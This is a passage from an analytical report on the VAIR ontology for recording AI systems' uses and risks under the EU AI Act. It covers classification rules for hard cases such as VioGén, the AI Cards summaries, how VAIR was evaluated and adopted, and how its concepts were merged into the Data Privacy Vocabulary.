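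The query can't find what a provider left out. If Proctify's entry didn't list an impact, the chain would be incomplete and the system wouldn't appear in the results. An empty result could mean that no system discriminates or that nobody recorded the discrimination, so an authority should check that the entries are complete before relying on the result.

Golpayegani wrote a stricter query that checks, yes or no, whether a system has a logging measure against harm to this right. The query requires the control to be linked to the specific risk, consequence or impact. The printed Proctify description links bias testing to the system as a whole, which is too vague for a system with four risks. A provider should link each control to the risk, consequence or impact it is meant to address.

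### VioGén as a hard case

VioGén, whose scores help the Spanish police decide which victims of gender violence get protection, is harder to classify. Golpayegani and colleagues think it may fall under two points of Annex III:

| | Point 6(a), law enforcement | Point 5(a), public services |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime | Evaluating eligibility for essential public assistance |
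| Domain | `LawEnforcement` | `PublicService` |
| Purpose | `AssessingRiskOfBecomingVictimOfCrime` | `EvaluatingEligibilityForPublicAssistanceServices` |
| Deployer | `LawEnforcementAuthority` | `PublicAuthority` |

Point 6(a) clearly fits. Point 5(a) is more debatable, because it depends on whether police protection counts as "essential public assistance". VAIR can be used to record either reading, but not to determine which is correct.

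The system is high-risk under either point, but providers register systems under point 5 in the public part of the EU database and systems under point 6 in a part the public can't see. Recording only the law enforcement purpose could therefore make the system less visible to the people it affects.

A provider that covered both uses in one description could also get the wrong result. If the rules for points 5(a) and 6(a) follow the same pattern as the published rule for 6(e), each requires every value to match, so a description with both domains and both purposes would satisfy neither. The provider would have to describe the two uses separately. VAIR's definition of `LawEnforcementAuthority` begins with "any public authority", but VAIR doesn't place the term under `PublicAuthority`, so the description for point 5(a) would need to state that the police are both.

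Recording the risks is difficult too. VioGén's scores depended on a questionnaire that victims answered when they reported an attack, and ambiguous questions or bad timing could make the answers misleading. A provider could record this as `ErroneousInputData`, with `DegradedAccuracy` as the consequence and `PhysicalInjury` as the impact. The officers' power to raise a score corresponds to VAIR's control `OverridingOutcome`.

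The officers' overreliance weakened this control, so a register that listed only the inaccurate score and the control would understate the risk. Overreliance needs its own entry and control, such as training officers to question low scores or requiring a second officer to review them. VAIR's `UserTraining` covers the training, but the provider would have to decide whether training is enough.

### AI Cards, AIUP and AICat

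A full technical file is too long for most readers and often confidential. Golpayegani and researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre therefore designed AI Cards. An AI Card is a one-page visual summary of a system in a particular use, with a machine-readable version built from AIRO and VAIR. Software can generate the page by querying that version, so a provider can update the data and produce a new card.

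The card has nine sections:

1. General information, such as the version and provider
2. Intended use, which gives the five concepts and the place of use
3. Key components, with links to their own documentation
4. Data processing, including its legal basis
5. Human involvement
6. Risk profile
7. Quality, shown as a chart of measures such as accuracy and robustness
8. Changes that the provider has planned in advance
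9. Compliance and certification

The section on human involvement covers whether people are meant to be involved, whether they interact with the system, whether they know about it, and how much control they have over its output. For Proctify, a flatmate who walks through the room during an exam is an unintended subject, and a description that mentions only students would leave the flatmate out.

The risk profile summarises likelihood, severity and residual risk for health and safety, fundamental rights, society and the environment. It also shows which kinds of control the provider uses, such as human oversight or logging. It doesn't trace each harm to its source, so a university that wanted to know why Proctify was less accurate for some students would need the machine-readable version. That omission seems reasonable in a one-page summary, as long as the provider shares both.

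Golpayegani also developed two related formats. AIUP (AI Use Policy) extends a W3C language for permissions and duties so that a provider can state, for example, that a university may use Proctify to supervise exams only if it trains instructors not to over-rely on the alarms. AICat extends a W3C vocabulary for data catalogues to AI systems and models, so that the EU database or a company's catalogue could list them in searchable form.

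### Why this is not a full Annex IV file

Annex IV requires a detailed description of the risk management system, and a register is only one part of that. Golpayegani used ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI within an organisation, to work out what such a description should contain. She grouped the information under four headings:

- the context of the system and the organisation
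- the policies, responsibilities and resources for managing risk
- the processes before, during and after the system's operation
- the results, such as the risks and controls that the provider identified

AIRO and VAIR mainly cover the results and part of the context, but not activities, so the provider needs other records to show who carried out a risk assessment, in what order the steps happened, and how it corrected a problem that an audit found. Golpayegani and colleagues' SPARQL queries can retrieve only the Annex IV information that the two vocabularies describe, so their description of the queries as generating technical documentation "according to Annex IV" is too generous.

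The register can record Proctify's bias testing as a control and link to a `TestReport`, but details of who ran each test, what they found and what the provider changed afterwards appear only in the report. For VioGén, the vocabulary can record that officers could raise a score, but not how often they did.

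## How VAIR has been tested and who has used it

Golpayegani checked that VAIR has the terms needed for the Annex III rules and that its files are technically sound. Her survey of 50 people about AI Cards, the one-page summaries built on AIRO and VAIR, gives some indirect evidence that the vocabulary is useful. Nobody appears to have tested VAIR on a real provider's compliance file, which isn't surprising because the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

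### Completeness

Golpayegani set VAIR's requirements through competency questions, which are questions an ontology must be able to answer. She derived four sets from the Act, on identifying high-risk systems, describing a system's intended purpose, documenting its risks and registering it in the EU database. The first set includes the five questions about Annex III. When she checked, AIRO had a concept and a relation for each of these five questions, and VAIR had every specific term used in the Annex III rules.

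This result is modest because Golpayegani wrote VAIR partly to supply those terms, but it does mean that no rule depends on a term VAIR lacks. She says she assessed VAIR's completeness only for describing Annex III uses, so a provider can't tell from this check whether VAIR has enough risk sources, harms or controls.

She also tried each rule on two invented descriptions, one that met the conditions and one that didn't, for roughly 50 test cases across the 25 uses in Annex III. These tests would expose a rule that never detects a high-risk system or one that flags everything, but they would miss subtler mistakes. The rule for point 6(e) has five conditions, so showing that each one matters takes at least five negative cases, each failing a different condition. A positive case with a single purpose also can't reveal the rule's problem with multiple purposes.

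Golpayegani and colleagues then used AIRO and VAIR to describe three systems: the fictional Proctify, Uber's ID check and VioGén. They chose the two real ones from AIAAIC, a public repository of more than 2,200 AI incidents, looking for well-documented systems from different domains that were very likely high-risk. The descriptions show that VAIR can be used in more than one sector. But the selection left out borderline systems, which are the ones providers most need help with.

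The researchers who built VAIR also wrote the descriptions. They don't report a trial in which two people described the same system independently. Such a trial would take little effort, and it would show whether VAIR's near-duplicate terms lead people to different descriptions.

The printed excerpt from the Proctify description uses eight VAIR terms, but none of them describes a risk or a control, so it hardly tests the risk vocabulary.

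The legal analysis behind VAIR had more outside scrutiny. Golpayegani discussed her reading of the Act's documentation requirements with nine experts at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, who gave their personal opinions, not the Commission's position.

### Technical quality

Golpayegani ran AIRO and VAIR through two reasoners, FaCT++ and HermiT. A reasoner is a program that works out what follows from an ontology's statements and reports any contradictions. For example, it would report a contradiction if an ontology stated that nothing can be both a purpose and a capability, but listed something as both. It cannot detect a misplaced term if the ontology allows the term to be there.

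She also used OOPS!, a scanner that looks for common mistakes in how people build ontologies. Five kinds of warning remained:

| Warning | What it means | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing annotations | Some classes and relations have no definition | They come from other vocabularies |
| Missing disjointness | Nothing states that certain classes can't share members | Some classes can share members |
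| Missing domain or range | Some relations accept any subject or object | This keeps AIRO flexible |
| Missing inverse relations | `hasRisk`, for example, has no matching "is risk of" | This keeps AIRO small |
| Undeclared equivalent classes | Two classes seem to mean the same thing | False alarm |

Most of these answers are reasonable, but the missing disjointness weakens the reasoners' clean result, because an ontology that rules out very little has few ways to be inconsistent. The last answer is harder to assess because Golpayegani and colleagues don't say which classes the scanner flagged, and VAIR does contain duplicates such as `AGI` and `GeneralAI`.

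The OOPS! service was also unavailable in September 2024, so Golpayegani couldn't scan the final versions for her thesis. The October 2026 paper lists the same five warnings and doesn't mention a later scan.

The other scanner, FOOPS!, measures how well an ontology follows the FAIR principles for data (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable). It checks things like permanent addresses, licences and descriptive metadata. AIRO and VAIR both got full marks, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to build on them, but neither scanner checks whether the content is right. VAIR, for example, puts the police in the wrong category.

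### The AI Cards survey

The survey had 50 participants in three groups. The largest group was 23 students on a data governance course at Dublin City University, some of whom already held notable positions in public bodies, companies or NGOs. Another 18 were members of ADAPT, the research centre where Golpayegani worked. Only nine were recruited through a wider call to people in industry, policy and standards who knew the Act.

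Participants read an introduction to AI Cards and could look at an example for Proctify. The questionnaire asked about their background, the visual card, the machine-readable version and the framework as a whole. Of the 50 participants, 86% considered the visual card useful or very useful for giving key information. In response to their comments, Golpayegani added details such as the source of the data and the legal basis for processing it.

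The survey questions about the machine-readable version come closest to testing VAIR. Most participants thought this version would be at least somewhat useful for building automated tools, structuring the EU database and, with the most support, establishing a common language. These answers support the idea behind VAIR, but the participants weren't judging its 402 terms. Golpayegani treated the survey as only an indirect assessment of the ontologies.

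To measure usability, she adapted the System Usability Scale, a standard set of ten statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive and the even-numbered ones negative, so the score is:

2.5 × (20 + sum of the odd-numbered ratings − sum of the even-numbered ratings)

Scores range from 0 to 100, and someone who answers 3 to everything gets 50. AI Cards had a mean score of 62.95 and a median of 61.25. Golpayegani calls this "fairly good", which seems generous, since about 68 is usually considered average. She filled in eight missing ratings out of 500 with the median for the question, which can't have changed the scores much.

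The bigger problem is that participants didn't have to fill in a card. The scale is meant for people who have just used a product, but these participants had mostly read about one. For one of the adapted statements, they had to guess whether other people, "AI stakeholders", would like to use the framework frequently. The responses also suggested that users would need technical help. In a better test, compliance staff would document a system with and without VAIR, and an inspector would then try to find specific facts in both versions.

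### Comparison with other risk taxonomies

Golpayegani compared AIRO and VAIR with six older taxonomies, including the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, on nine criteria. Hers met every criterion except having a classification of harms, and no other taxonomy was aligned with the AI Act or the ISO/IEC standards. But she chose the criteria herself, and most of the other taxonomies were made for annotating incidents, so it isn't much of a criticism that they don't follow the Act.

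Three other taxonomies are probably more relevant to someone choosing one now. Golpayegani and colleagues describe each of them but don't score them against VAIR. The table puts their descriptions side by side:

| | Coverage | Format | Link to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAIR | 402 terms, of which 80 concern risk | OWL and SKOS | Takes many terms from the Act |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted by cause and by domain | Spreadsheet | None mentioned |
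| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Risks from training data, inference, outputs, non-technical causes and AI agents | Machine-readable | None mentioned |
| Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy | 10 main risks, 21 assessment areas and 70 narrower test categories | Machine-readable | Maps its risks to the Act and to standards |

The MIT repository is far better than VAIR for finding risks that a provider hasn't thought of. Its total isn't directly comparable with VAIR's 80 terms, though, because 74 frameworks will often list the same risk in different words. Golpayegani and colleagues say the repository isn't machine-readable. This is a little harsh, because programs can read spreadsheets, but a spreadsheet lacks the defined classes and relations of an ontology.

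Eticas is the closest competitor for an auditor, because its categories correspond to things someone can test and it is also linked to the Act. VAIR's main advantage over all three is that it describes the system's use as well as its risks, down to the purposes in Annex III.

### Who has used VAIR

By August 2024, the five papers from Golpayegani's doctorate had 25 citations that she knew of, excluding her own. She listed eight works that cited the 2023 paper behind VAIR. Five of them used the paper's five concepts for identifying high-risk systems, but she recorded none of the eight as reusing VAIR's terms.

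The most significant use of VAIR was in an impact-assessment template that Bogucka and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs published in 2024. The template uses the five concepts to describe what a system is for, and they suggest VAIR as a guide for filling in that part. They developed and tested the template with AI practitioners and compliance experts. Their testing is the best outside evidence that people can work with the five concepts, but it didn't test the terms VAIR lists under each one.

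Two other early projects came from PROTECT, the EU-funded research network that Golpayegani belonged to:

- HART, the Health AI Risk Taxonomy, lists risks from real incidents in healthcare. It extends AIRO, not VAIR, and Golpayegani was one of its five developers.
- A-ERAP is a tool that finds terms from VAIR and other PROTECT vocabularies in a written description of an AI system and links the text to them. It does use VAIR directly, but it isn't independent of VAIR's makers.

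Golpayegani and colleagues repeated the citation count in July 2026 using Google Scholar. They report 121 studies, 63 citing the AIRO paper and 58 citing the VAIR paper. Ten studies cite both, so there are really 111 different works. One work can appear in several rows here:

| How the work used the paper | AIRO paper | VAIR paper |
|---|---|---|
| Background information | 9 | 21 |
| Related work | 36 | 23 |
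| Legal analysis, especially the five concepts | 3 | 14 |
| The ontology or its terms | 22 | 8 |
| Development method | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 |
| Planned future use | 3 | 1 |

The VAIR paper has thus been more influential for its reading of the law than for its vocabulary. Only eight of the 58 works reused an ontology, and that category includes works that used the terms only as a list. The count also slightly overstates how many works are independent, because it excludes Golpayegani's own citations but includes those of her co-authors, such as a work by Rintamaki and Pandit that reused AIRO.

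VAIR has had some outside use since the thesis. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues (2025) used it to annotate reports of flaws in AI systems, and Neumaier, Dam and Kovac (2026) used it in a format for technical documentation. Ikhsan and colleagues (2025) used it to assess risks, although two of them had worked with Pandit on the first version of the Data Privacy Vocabulary.

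The count also includes two industrial research groups. IBM Research built AIRO into Risk Atlas Nexus, its system for managing AI risks. The Nokia group mostly used the five concepts, but for one paper it put definitions from AIRO and VAIR into prompts for a language model that analysed the harms in AI incidents. None of these uses is an example of a company using VAIR to comply with the Act.

### How VAIR's concepts entered the Data Privacy Vocabulary

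The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) began as a way to describe the processing of personal data under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. It is maintained by a W3C group, the Data Privacy Vocabularies and Controls Community Group (DPVCG). AIRO had already borrowed six of DPV's classes, such as "Data" and "Legal Basis", so the two overlapped. A company whose AI system processes personal data would rather use one vocabulary for both the GDPR and the AI Act. DPV also offered wider adoption and regular maintenance, which are hard for a doctoral project to sustain.

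Golpayegani and colleagues first asked the group to widen its scope. After discussion, the members agreed to cover AI as a technology and to split DPV into a core and several extensions. The researchers then proposed concepts from AIRO and VAIR, and the group decided which to accept. This was the first time DPV had taken in a large outside vocabulary.

The process is open but involves few people. Members discuss proposals on GitHub, by email and in meetings. In 2023, according to DPVCG's minutes, the group decided to keep a discussion about covering non-personal data open for weeks so that people on holiday could respond. A W3C (2026) agenda for a January meeting lists Golpayegani and Pandit as proposing AI Act concepts and Georg Krog, from the company Signatu, as reviewing them. DPVCG has also invited public comments on a draft before release.

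This gave VAIR's concepts a review they hadn't had before, but not a fully independent one. *EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (Golpayegani, 2026), the specification of DPV's AI Act extension, lists five contributors, including Golpayegani and Pandit.

The first version of that extension, by Golpayegani (2024), came out on 1 August 2024 as part of DPV 2.0. The current release appears to be version 2.3, from 25 February 2026. DPVCG's *Changelog for DPV 2.3* (2026) gives a total of 9,982 concepts, though more than half are locations. These extensions matter most to a VAIR user:

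| Extension | Terms | Added in 2.3 | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 191 | 68 | Legal roles, documents, risk levels, high-risk and prohibited systems |
| AI | 257 | 47 | Techniques, capabilities and types of system, now including large language models and AI agents |
| Risk | 565 | 15 | Risks, consequences, impacts and controls |
| Technology | 199 | 3 | General terms for technologies and the people involved |
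| EU rights | 144 | 0 | Fundamental rights and freedoms |

Some of VAIR's content survived almost unchanged. Its 11 domains closely resemble the 11 "sectors" in the AI Act extension, and documents such as `TestReport` are there too. Other parts changed:

- **Risk:** The extension uses the Act's definition instead of AIRO's.
- **Misuse:** It has a term for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which VAIR lacks.
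- **Purposes:** It has no equivalent of VAIR's long list of purposes. Version 2.3 instead has one term for each of the 25 uses in Annex III, along with 20 for the product laws in Annex I and eight for prohibited practices.

The most important change is to purposes. In VAIR, the provider of Proctify states that the tool detects prohibited behaviour during tests, and a rule classifies it as high-risk. With DPV, the provider can label the tool `HighRiskAISystem-AnnexIII-3-d`, but must already know that the label applies. Golpayegani lists the criteria for detecting high-risk systems as future work.

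### Choosing between VAIR and DPV

For a new risk register, DPV is probably the better choice. It has many more terms for harms and rights, which are VAIR's weakest areas, and it can describe the same system's duties under the GDPR. It also has numbered releases with a list of changes. The list for 2.3, for example, includes two old terms for high-risk levels that users should replace.

VAIR is still better for working out whether Annex III covers a system, because the existing rules and web tool use its terms. Golpayegani and colleagues also argue that AIRO and VAIR are easier to reuse because they are narrower in scope. They found only two studies that had used AIRO's concepts through DPV, so it seems that most researchers so far either agree or haven't noticed the DPV option.

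A provider can use VAIR for the purpose and DPV for the harms. Software will treat `TestReport` in VAIR and `TestReport` in DPV as unrelated unless someone links them, because the two terms have different addresses.

DPV has no more official status than VAIR. Golpayegani's specification for the AI Act extension is labelled a "Final Community Group Report", but it carries a notice that it is "not a W3C Standard" and isn't on the track to become one.

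Version 2.3 is also slightly out of date. The July amendments, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. DPV's eight terms for prohibited practices don't cover these newly banned systems. DPVCG had tentatively planned version 2.4 for July, but it doesn't seem to have come out.
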